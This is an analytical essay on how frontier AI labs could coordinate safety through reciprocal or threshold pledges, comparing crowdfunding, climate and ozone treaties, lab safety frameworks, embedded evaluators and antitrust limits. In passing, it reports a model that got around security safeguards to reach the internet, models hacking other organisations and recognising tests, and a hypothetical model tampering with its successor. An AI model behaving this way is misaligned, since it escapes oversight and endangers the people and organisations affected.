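The promise of a refund raised total donations by 21 percent, through a larger average gift rather than more donors. A single gift of $250 accounts for almost half the increase. Two of the three groups with refunds missed their goals and got their money back. The centre therefore kept $1,775 from the groups with refunds and $2,492 from the groups without them.

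Seed money had a much larger effect. Raising it from 10 to 67 percent of the price increased donations more than fivefold. This is some evidence that a lab should take a visible precaution before asking its rivals to sign a pledge. However, seed money both shows that someone trusts the project and reduces the amount still needed, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

### Campaigns that choose their own rule

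Crowdfunding provides far more data. Every Kickstarter campaign is all-or-nothing, so the organiser receives the money only if pledges reach a stated goal. Indiegogo lets organisers choose between this model and keeping whatever they raise. Cumming, Leboeuf and Schwienbacher (2020), in *Crowdfunding models*, studied 22,850 Indiegogo campaigns from 2011 to 2013, of which only 5.2 percent were all-or-nothing. The all-or-nothing campaigns had higher average goals ($31,397, compared with $20,478 for the others), yet 34 percent of them reached their goal, compared with 17 percent of the others.

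We can't conclude that the all-or-nothing rule doubled the success rate, because organisers with stronger projects may be more willing to choose it. Cumming and colleagues argue that choosing the rule is a believable sign of quality, since an organiser with a weak project would probably end up with nothing. A reciprocal pledge is a weaker signal, because a lab that signs loses nothing if too few others join.

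*The Role of Provision Points in Online Crowdfunding* (Burtch, Hong and Liu, 2018) examines how visitors to a large crowdfunding site responded to the money a campaign had already raised. It analyses more than 250,000 visits and controls for fixed differences between campaigns, so it is less vulnerable to bias from organisers choosing whether their campaign is all-or-nothing. Visitors were more likely to give, and gave more, when a campaign had already raised more. In all-or-nothing campaigns, this link was weaker early on but stronger near the deadline. An all-or-nothing pledge might similarly make labs more willing to sign early, while labs that hadn't signed as the deadline approached would pay close attention to who had.

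### Participation thresholds in three treaties

A treaty generally binds only the countries that ratify it, meaning they formally agree to be bound. Many treaties also have a participation threshold, so they take effect, or "enter into force", only once enough countries have ratified them.

The three best-known environmental examples set a minimum number of countries and a minimum share of the problem that those countries had to cover.

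| Treaty | Countries needed | Share they had to cover | Adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 11 | Two thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled chemicals in 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 | 55% of industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 | December 1997 | February 2005 |
| Paris Agreement | 55 | 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions | December 2015 | November 2016 |

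Under Article 16, the Montreal Protocol could take effect no earlier than 1 January 1989, and enough countries had ratified by then. Ratifying countries had to account for a minimum share of global consumption, which made it very hard for the treaty to take effect without the United States, the largest consumer. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), US industries used a third of all the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) produced worldwide in 1987. If the United States had stayed out, nearly every other significant consumer would have had to join.

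Kyoto's threshold allowed countries with up to 45 percent of the industrialised group's emissions to stay outside. The United States signed but never ratified. After it withdrew its support in 2001, the treaty could not take effect without Russia, as UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact* explains. Russia had 17 percent of the group's emissions, and its ratification in November 2004 took the treaty past the threshold. Russia pointed out its importance in a declaration in the United Nations record of ratifications. A threshold can give a late joiner a great deal of bargaining power.

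The required number of countries did not hold up the treaty, which had 128 parties when it met its conditions, more than twice as many as it needed. But only thirty industrialised countries had binding targets. China, for example, ratified in 2002 without taking one on. Similarly, ten small developers could satisfy a pledge among AI companies that required only ten signatures. Requiring signers to control most of the world's frontier computing power would prevent this.

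Kyoto's threshold also applied only to the treaty's entry into force. Canada's withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the first target period ended, and the treaty stayed in force for all other parties.

The Paris Agreement met its threshold in less than a year. Ratifying it committed countries to relatively little, because each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave again. The threshold ensured that the agreement began with broad support, but not that countries would set ambitious targets or stay.

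### Why Montreal penalised outsiders

Once a treaty is in force, its participation threshold gives other countries no further reason to join. A country outside the Montreal Protocol would have benefited from the recovering ozone layer anyway, and its factories could have taken business from those in member countries.

The Protocol therefore bans trade in the controlled chemicals between members and non-members. Duncan Brack explains in a study of its trade measures that members also had to draw up a list of products containing the chemicals and, unless they objected to the list, stop importing those products from non-members. Non-members that could show they were meeting the Protocol's limits were exempt. Negotiators later disagreed about whether the main purpose was to get countries to join or to stop the industry from moving to countries outside the treaty.

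Trade bans work best when many countries have joined the treaty, and a participation threshold can help it reach that many members. Ignoring the benefit of a healthier ozone layer, suppose 20 countries trade equally with one another, the controls cost each country 5, and losing trade with any one country costs it 1.

- If the treaty has 5 members, a country that joins pays 5 for the controls and loses trade with 14 non-members, for a total cost of 19. Staying outside costs it 5, so it stays outside.
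- If the treaty has 14 members, joining costs 10, because there are only 5 non-members left to lose trade with. Staying outside costs 14, so the country joins.

With a threshold of 14, no country loses any trade until the treaty has enough members to attract the rest. The trade bans then give the remaining countries a reason to join. Without the bans, a country facing the same 14 members would save 5 by staying outside.

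An accounting rule added to the pressure by giving exporters a reason to persuade their customers to join. The Protocol calculates a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 members could no longer subtract exports to non-members. A country that produced 100 tonnes and exported 30 to a non-member would have counted 70 tonnes against its limit before 1993, and all 100 from then on.

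By 1997 the Protocol had 163 parties. It is hard to say how many joined because of the trade restrictions, since the Protocol also offered developing countries financial help and an extra ten years to comply, and substitutes for the chemicals were cheaper than industry had predicted. Still, the restrictions gave countries a reason to join after the treaty had taken effect, and Kyoto had nothing comparable.

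### Whether countries choose easy thresholds

A sceptic could argue that participation thresholds rarely change what countries do. Negotiators have a good idea of which countries will ratify, and they don't want their treaty to fail, so they choose a threshold they expect to meet. Suppose ten countries are negotiating and six would ratify whatever the others did. A threshold of six wouldn't change any country's decision. A threshold of eight might persuade two more countries to ratify, since the treaty would fail without them, but it might also leave the original six with no treaty, so cautious negotiators will choose six.

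The Paris Agreement fits this argument fairly well, and crowdfunding offers a parallel. Wessel, Gleasure and Kauffman (2021), in *Sustainability of Rewards-Based Crowdfunding*, argue that the all-or-nothing rule encourages organisers to set low targets. Campaigns with very low targets were more likely to get funded, but their backers were less likely to be satisfied with the results.

One reply is that each of the six countries may be willing to ratify only if it can be sure of not acting alone, in which case even a threshold of six matters. Some thresholds were also hard to meet, as Kyoto's delay of more than seven years shows. But a demanding threshold works only if the willing countries would actually abandon the treaty when too few others join.

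A treaty with modest initial requirements can also become demanding. The Montreal Protocol originally required industrialised countries to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by 1998. By 1992 its members had agreed to end nearly all of both by the end of 1995. They could do this quickly because a decision to tighten existing limits binds every member after six months, without new ratifications.

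These cases suggest that thresholds are better at reassuring parties that already want to act than at persuading those that don't. But the evidence is limited, because we can't see what would have happened to the same treaties with different thresholds.

### The closest case to frontier labs

Of these examples, the Montreal Protocol most resembles a pledge among frontier labs.

| | Green electricity trial | Kyoto Protocol | Montreal Protocol | Frontier labs |
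|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants needed | 12,000 households | 55 countries, including large emitters | 11 countries, including large consumers | A handful of companies |
| Rivalry | None | Some, between national industries | Some, between chemical producers | Intense |
| Ease of checking | Easy, since payments appear on bills | Moderate | Fairly easy, though some illegal trade occurred | Hard, since much of the work is internal |
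| Penalty for staying outside | None | None | Trade bans | None that labs control themselves |

In both cases, a few participants account for most of the problem and compete commercially. The Protocol's negotiators argued over whether to limit production or consumption, and decided to limit both so that no region would gain too much of a commercial advantage. Labs would face a similar argument over how to measure safety effort, because a limit on total computing power and a minimum share for safety research would favour different companies.

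But the Protocol had advantages that a pledge among labs would lack. Its members could track a short list of chemicals through production and trade figures, and they could shut outsiders out of their markets. Labs would probably need governments to impose a similar penalty, for example by restricting access to chips or customers.

Chemical companies that gave up CFCs could also hope to keep their customers by selling them substitutes. In October 1986, almost a year before countries agreed the Protocol, DuPont, the main US producer, announced that substitutes for the main CFCs could be widely available within five years, given the right incentives. An AI lab that delays a more capable model may have nothing comparable to offer its customers.

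## What frontier labs have promised, compared with threshold pledges

None of the main promises by frontier labs works like the Montreal Protocol, which could take effect only once countries with a stated share of global consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals had ratified it. Most depend on how capable a lab's own models become. A few depend on what rivals do, and some of these let a lab do less for safety instead of committing it to do more.

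### Promises that depend on a lab's own models

An if-then commitment is a promise to put specified safeguards in place if a model reaches a capability threshold. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the example of a model that could help a novice build a weapon of mass destruction. A lab would promise in advance to protect such a model against misuse and theft, and to delay it if the protections weren't ready. People who disagree about whether AI will become this dangerous can still agree on the promise, because the lab would have to do little if no model becomes that dangerous.

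Sixteen companies adopted this approach in May 2024, when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each agreed to set thresholds above which it would consider risks intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below them. Each company chooses its own thresholds, and its promise doesn't depend on whether the other fifteen keep theirs.

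OpenAI's version is its Preparedness Framework, which has two main capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The framework therefore requires stronger safeguards for Astra. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly links safeguards to "critical capability levels".

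Anthropic has moved furthest from the original idea. It at first committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards kept the risks acceptable. A rewrite in February 2026 dropped that commitment. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

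Anthropic's policy still sets a threshold for automated AI research, which a model meets if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if automation has probably doubled the pace of AI progress and seems likely to speed it up further. In the policy's example, models normally improve ninefold in a year, so doubling the pace would fit two years' progress into one, an 81-fold improvement. Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, test its models' alignment and publish externally reviewed reports, but none of these plans requires a pause.

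It is also hard to tell when the threshold has been met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a disagreement over Anthropic's August risk report, which put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted version. It considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. On 10 November, Anthropic declared in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It was still "evaluating the implications". Anthropic interprets its own promise, so when the evidence is this close to the threshold, the promise is only as firm as the company's judgement.

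If-then commitments also don't reduce the incentive to free ride, since a lab that delays a model because of its own threshold still takes the whole loss itself.

### Permission to do less if a rival does

Labs have dealt with this problem partly by reserving the right to relax their own rules. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so this wording may not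 last.

Google DeepMind took a similar position in February 2025. It called the safety of frontier AI a global public good and said its own adoption of its framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic employee about the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, points out that earlier versions always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers weren't adhering to similar ones.

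The argument for these clauses is reasonable. If a rival has released a model that helps people make biological weapons, people blocked by a careful lab's safeguards can use the rival's model instead. The safeguards then prevent little harm and may still drive customers away.

The argument is weaker when the danger is a lab losing control of its own model, because each lab then adds its own risk. In the earlier example of three labs that could each cause a disaster, careless rivals made a lab's effort less valuable but far from worthless.

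A clause that permits labs to relax can also lower the safety effort of labs that would otherwise have been careful. Suppose three labs each make an effort of 9, and each may drop to one unit above the effort of the least careful developer. A fourth developer then releases a model after an effort of 3, so the other three can drop to 4. If the newcomer later raises its effort to 8, the clause doesn't require the others to raise theirs again.

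Now suppose the three labs start at 4, and each promises to make an effort of 9 if the other two do. If one refuses, they stay at 4, and if all agree, they rise to 9. The pledge can raise effort from where it started, while the permission can only lower it. (The pledge does have one drawback, which is that labs might hold back effort beforehand to have something to bargain with.)

The permission is also easy to trigger, since one careless developer is enough. If each of five rivals independently has a 10 percent chance of releasing a dangerous model without comparable safeguards in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 41 percent. With ten rivals, it is 65 percent. A reciprocal pledge can avoid this problem by naming the labs whose actions count.

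In theory, a threat to relax could sometimes keep effort high. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms keep pacing because each knows that if it speeds up, the other will race. But this works only if the firm tempted to speed up expects to lose by doing so. A small developer that wants attention for its first powerful model probably won't be deterred by a clause in OpenAI's framework, particularly one in which OpenAI says only what it "may" do.

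Anthropic's rewrite suggests that a lab may change its commitments before any rival has been careless. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The six-month plan without a threshold unravels in much the same way, because each lab expects the others to stop.

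### Promises to do more if rivals do

In place of its old commitment, Anthropic adopted three that depend on competitors. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the automated research threshold:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it will delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
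- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments of this kind, it will delay as needed to "meet or exceed" their overall reduction in risk.
- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, a leader can take more precautions when its rivals are further behind, which is a reason to make the first commitment depend on a lead. The second commitment is the closest any lab's policy comes to a reciprocal pledge. Its participation threshold is met only when every competitor at the same level has already acted.

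Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. That seems to describe late 2026, and such a race is when labs most need an agreement. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances, but it doesn't promise to.

Every lab could copy the second commitment and still be careless. If three careless labs had all made it, each would be waiting for evidence that the other two had already improved, though three careful labs would each have a reason to stay careful. The labs would be in an assurance game, with nothing to move them from all being careless to all being careful.

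Reischmann and Oechssler's rule solves this problem by making each lab's promise depend on what the others have offered to do rather than on what they have already done, so all three labs can start together.

Anthropic also said in mid-2026 that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said much the same in January. Taken at face value, these remarks suggest the two companies are in an assurance game, since neither would race ahead if it were sure its rivals had stopped. However, an expectation is weaker than a promise, and neither company has said how long it would pause or exactly which competitors would have to join.

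OpenAI made a more drastic promise in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

A promise like this could make a race much safer. In the example from Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader 0.2 ahead of the runner-up chose a safety level of 0.4. If the runner-up dropped out and the next team was 0.5 behind, the leader could choose full safety without falling behind. But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival shares its values and is close enough to AGI, and a lab in a tight race can easily conclude that it is the most responsible competitor. OpenAI is still competing with Anthropic and Google.

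### Steps that wait for nobody

The clearest commitments of 2026 don't depend on what rivals do. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so they can check whether the company is following its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei presented this as the first of three steps, followed by coordination among companies in democratic countries and then among governments worldwide. Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the evaluators had started work by November.

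Anthropic announced two further steps on 30 November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research to improve future models. It has also delayed pre-training, the long first stage of training, for its next model until at least January. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision.

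The 14-day wait requires little of a lab. A lab that trained four such models a year would wait 56 days in total and could keep using older models for research in the meantime. Amodei describes the wait as a small first step towards a speed limit.

The delay could matter more, though news reports describe it differently. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) calls it a pause in the general release of new models. Postponing pre-training delays the next model itself, whereas a lab that only postpones a release can still use its newest model internally, so its research might hardly slow down.

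OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. The pause came after one of its models got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access.

These steps could influence rivals even if no rival is obliged to respond. Amodei argues that good practices spread through hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but suspects that some candidates name the practice mainly to show they would fit in at Anthropic. He also objects that a company setting an example from the front of the race encourages others to race too. Amodei accepts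 that being ahead speeds up the field.

The experiments give some support for going first. In List and Lucking-Reiley's fundraising trial, people gave far more when the organiser already had most of the money, and many people in laboratory games contribute more when others do. The evaluators could also make later pledges easier, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sustain pacing under a wider range of conditions if they find out quickly when a rival secretly speeds up.

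### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia made a joint promise by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and bring in an independent outside auditor. An independent board committee should oversee all of this.

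The accord creates no new legal requirements. President Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its approach as telling companies to police themselves. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

Although the companies signed together, their promises aren't conditional on one another. The accord has no rule for what happens if one of them leaves or ignores it. It covers how companies check their controls but doesn't specify how much effort they should put into safety. A lab could probably satisfy it while spending 1 percent of its computing power on safety research. The accord doesn't limit speed either, so Gan's model predicts it won't slow the race.

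Its most useful parts for a future pledge may be the outside auditors and the agreement to meet regularly to set common standards. A group that already has both could add a conditional promise more easily than one that has neither.

### What employees have offered

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a staff statement, asks the US government for help with tools to slow AI development. It has since reached 1,386 signatures, but the signers don't promise to do anything themselves.

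A statement like this can still help in an assurance game, where people need to know that others share their concerns. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave this as a reason for signing, writing that it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He also wrote that he would like labs to start designing these mechanisms before the government gets involved.

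A proposal posted online in May 2026 comes closer to a true participation threshold. Individual researchers would promise to stop working on AI capabilities for a set number of months, but the promise would take effect only if enough of their peers across the frontier labs made it too. Signers could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would show how many people had signed at each lab without naming the labs.

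The proposal has a delayed start, which protects people from acting alone, and a running total like a crowdfunding page's. But it does not specify the number of signatures or the number of months.

If a walkout required 1,000 researchers to sign and 900 of them worked at the same lab, it would mostly help that lab's rivals overtake it. The organisers could prevent this by also requiring a minimum share of researchers at every lab to sign, much as the Kyoto Protocol took effect only after ratification by a minimum number of countries that included enough industrialised ones to account for a set share of emissions.

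Researchers who walked out could lose their jobs, and those in the United States on employer-sponsored visas might then have only 60 days to find a new sponsor. The organisers would need to confirm that signers worked at the labs without exposing them to their employers. A walkout may also become less effective over time, since AI is taking over more of the research.

### What a threshold pledge would add

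The table compares these promises with a provision point mechanism.

| Promise | Amount of effort | Condition | Who must join | If too few join | Who checks | Penalty for breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provision point mechanism | A stated total | Contributions reach the total | Enough people to reach it | Contributors get refunds | The collector | Not needed, since the collector has the money |
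| If-then commitments | Safeguards the lab considers adequate | The lab's model reaches a capability threshold | Nobody else | Makes no difference | Mainly the lab, with some outside review | None in the promise |
| OpenAI's permission to adjust | Less than before, but more than the careless rival | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Every rival must stay careful | OpenAI may relax its safeguards | OpenAI | None |
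| Anthropic's pledge to match careful rivals | At least as much as those rivals | Strong evidence that they are all careful | All competitors with highly capable models | No commitment to delay | Anthropic | None |
| OpenAI's charter | OpenAI stops competing | A safety-conscious rival is close to AGI | One such rival | OpenAI keeps competing | OpenAI | None |
| Anthropic's steps in late 2026 | Outside evaluators, a 14-day wait and a delayed training run | None | Nobody else | Anthropic acts alone | Partly the outside evaluators | None |
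| White House Accord | Monitoring and audits, with no amounts | None | Nobody else | Signers are still committed | Auditors and a board committee | None |
| Proposed researcher walkout | Some months away from capabilities work | Enough researchers sign | An unspecified number across labs | Nobody walks out | Not settled | None |

The most basic omission is that nobody has said how much safety effort the labs need to make in total. The labs also have no common unit for measuring it. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20 percent, while Anthropic measures its wait in days, and there is no obvious way to add the two together.

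The promises also have no equivalent of the collector. When a lab's promise depends on its rivals, the lab decides for itself whether they have done enough, and it has an interest in deciding that they haven't. No one holds a deposit that the lab would lose by breaking its promise. California can fine large developers that don't follow the safety frameworks its law requires them to publish, but Anthropic says it handles such legal requirements in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

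Nobody has offered labs a bonus for signing a pledge that then fails to attract enough other signatories. This may be the least important gap, because a lab loses little by signing a pledge that hasn't taken effect.

Both leading labs say they want collective action. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI supports pacing through "collective action among frontier labs" and government measures. It has also promised concrete proposals. Lotz reports that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have called for shared safety standards and limits on how intelligent AI systems become.

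A first pledge could build on a step a lab has already taken. Anthropic, for example, could keep its 14-day wait and offer to wait 60 days if OpenAI and Google DeepMind made the same offer. If either refused, Anthropic would still wait 14 days and be no worse off. Reischmann's rule for graded contributions relies on the same protection for a participant whose offer is refused. Unlike any promise in the table, this pledge would state an amount, name the participants and take effect as soon as they had all signed. It would still need an inspector and a penalty.

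### Whether labs have kept their promises

Much of the evidence about compliance comes from the labs themselves. Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short of its policy in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, changed some tests without updating the policy, left some basic techniques out of its testing, and didn't design the tests in one area to provide the required safety margin. The company judged that all four posed minimal risk. These lapses are minor, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them. But in three of the four cases, it responded partly by changing the policy, for example by extending the interval between tests from three months to six.

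Anthropic has also changed more important rules shortly before they might have applied. In May 2025, it narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, eight days before first applying it. On 10 February 2026, it said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for AI research. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy. The company gave other reasons for these changes, and a threshold written years earlier may be a poor fit, so the timing doesn't prove that it was avoiding an obligation. Still, rivals deciding whether to rely on a lab's promise would have to consider how easily the lab can rewrite it.

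Anthropic has kept other promises. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for each clearly more capable model, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company built an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards almost three months ahead of schedule. Anthropic both set that goal and judged whether it had met it.

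OpenAI's record is mixed too. In 2023 it promised one safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured, but Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received that amount. OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. In 2026 it classified Astra as Critical, which created obligations that a less scrupulous company might have avoided. But Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns months before its models hacked into other organisations' systems. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

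In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by not publishing full safety information when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google said it was fulfilling the commitments.

Independent comparisons are rare. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on promises they made to the Biden administration. The average score was just over half the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. The scores are based on what companies disclosed, so a company that did more than it disclosed would score too low.

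Labs seem to have kept promises to test models and publish reports more reliably than promises to give up computing power or time. OpenAI's 20 percent compute pledge and Anthropic's original commitment to pause were two of the most demanding promises any lab had made, and neither depended on rivals doing the same. Their failure is therefore better evidence about unilateral promises than about reciprocal ones, which no frontier lab has yet had to keep.

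## Verification, competition law and labs that do not join

Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed to wait 60 days before using each new model for research on its successors. Each would want proof that the other two were waiting, and its lawyers would want to know whether the agreement was legal. All three would also worry about competitors that hadn't signed.

### What outsiders can measure

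Some kinds of safety effort are much easier to check than others. Anyone can see when a lab releases a model. Labs usually keep the amount of compute in a training run secret, but an inspector could work it out from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10^26 operations. The inspector could compare this figure with the data centre's electricity use, but would need to be sure that the lab had no other data centres.

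A waiting period leaves records too, such as the date training ended and logs of who used the model afterwards. But it is hard to decide when training ends. The pledge would have to cover checkpoints, which are copies of a model that labs save during training. In a 90-day training run, the checkpoint from day 80 may be almost as good as the finished model, and a lab could start using it for research before the official wait began.

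| What a lab might pledge | How to check it | Main weakness | Can labs pledge an amount? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later public release | Public record | The lab can still use the model internally | Yes, in days |
| Wait before internal research use | Training dates and usage logs | The lab may use earlier checkpoints | Yes, in days |
| Limit on training compute | Chip counts, running time and electricity use | Better methods achieve more with the same compute | Yes, in operations |
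| Share of compute for safety | The lab's accounts | The lab can relabel research | Only roughly |
| Limit on unreleased capabilities | Tests of internal models | Models may recognise a test | Only roughly |
| High-quality safety work | Expert judgement | Experts disagree | No |

Labs can pledge graded levels of effort only to the extent that inspectors can measure them. If inspectors can measure the share of a lab's resources that goes to safety only to within five percentage points, a lab that promised 20 percent can deliver 15 without being caught. For the quality of safety work, labs would have to make yes-or-no promises instead, such as running a particular test or admitting an evaluator.

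Waiting time is the easiest thing for labs to pledge in graduated amounts. It measures safety effort imperfectly, because a lab could wait 60 days and learn nothing. But in Gan's model, labs that had to spend more on safety research still raced, so a pledge that limits speed has an advantage over one that only sets a safety budget.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Testing a finished model just before release would not be enough to verify that a lab had waited before using it internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives further reasons for having outsiders work inside a lab. A model that doesn't share its developer's goals could do harm long before its release, for example by tampering with its successor. The risk also depends on the lab's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't judge from the model alone.

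Outside evaluators' access to AI labs has grown quickly in 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the nonprofit examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a report on catastrophic risks. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto its conclusions.

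Anthropic can still remove confidential information from what METR publishes. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. METR could publish its overall conclusions and say which relied on the removed evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what may be too commercially sensitive to publish.

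OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four organisations in November. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They can't publish anything they learn from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, they can report the refusal. METR's first assessment covers a single training run. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

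Some of these limits matter more than others for a pledge to wait. An evaluator would only need to publish a few dates and say whether the lab had kept its word, so keeping the underlying evidence secret would do little harm if rivals trusted the evaluator. It would be a serious problem if the evaluator could see only one training run, because the lab could break the pledge with a model from another run without the evaluator knowing.

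Judgements about safety are harder to share, and full access doesn't always settle them. METR and Anthropic researchers were very uncertain how to interpret the evidence in the October assessment. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR criticised the sample size and framing of a survey on how people used the model.

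### Whether the evaluators would stay independent

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are there only because governments require it. Karpf also argues that evaluators who earned a fifth as much as the lab employees beside them would eventually apply for jobs at the lab, and expects the result to resemble Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company it audited, which collapsed in 2001.

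Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, but they could still be tempted by a future job there. Under a reciprocal pledge, a lenient evaluator at one lab would harm the other signers, so those signers would have a reason to press for strict evaluation. Ordinary audits lack that pressure. The labs could pay evaluators from a common fund and let each lab's rivals help choose who inspects it.

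Evaluators don't have to catch every breach if the penalty is large enough. In the earlier three-lab example without a natural threshold, a lab that secretly stops contributing gains 1 + 3r, where r is the strength of rivalry. If r is 1, the lab gains 4, so the penalty has to be more than 4 if detection is certain and more than 8 if evaluators catch only half of all breaches.

False accusations could also destroy a pledge. Suppose evaluators have a 2 percent chance each month of wrongly accusing a given lab. With three labs, the chance of at least one false accusation within a year is 52 percent. The pledge should therefore give an accused lab a hearing instead of releasing its rivals immediately.

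### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

US antitrust law may prohibit such a pledge. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually apply a "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, but they treat some kinds of agreement as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that an agreement between competitors to limit output is a standard example of a per se violation, and that a court could see a coordinated pause as such an agreement.

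The risk depends on the design. Felstead considers a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models. It has several versions:

- If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk, because there is no agreement.
- If each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. But one lab's failed test still reduces another lab's output.
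- If the labs formally promise one another to pause, the risk is much higher.

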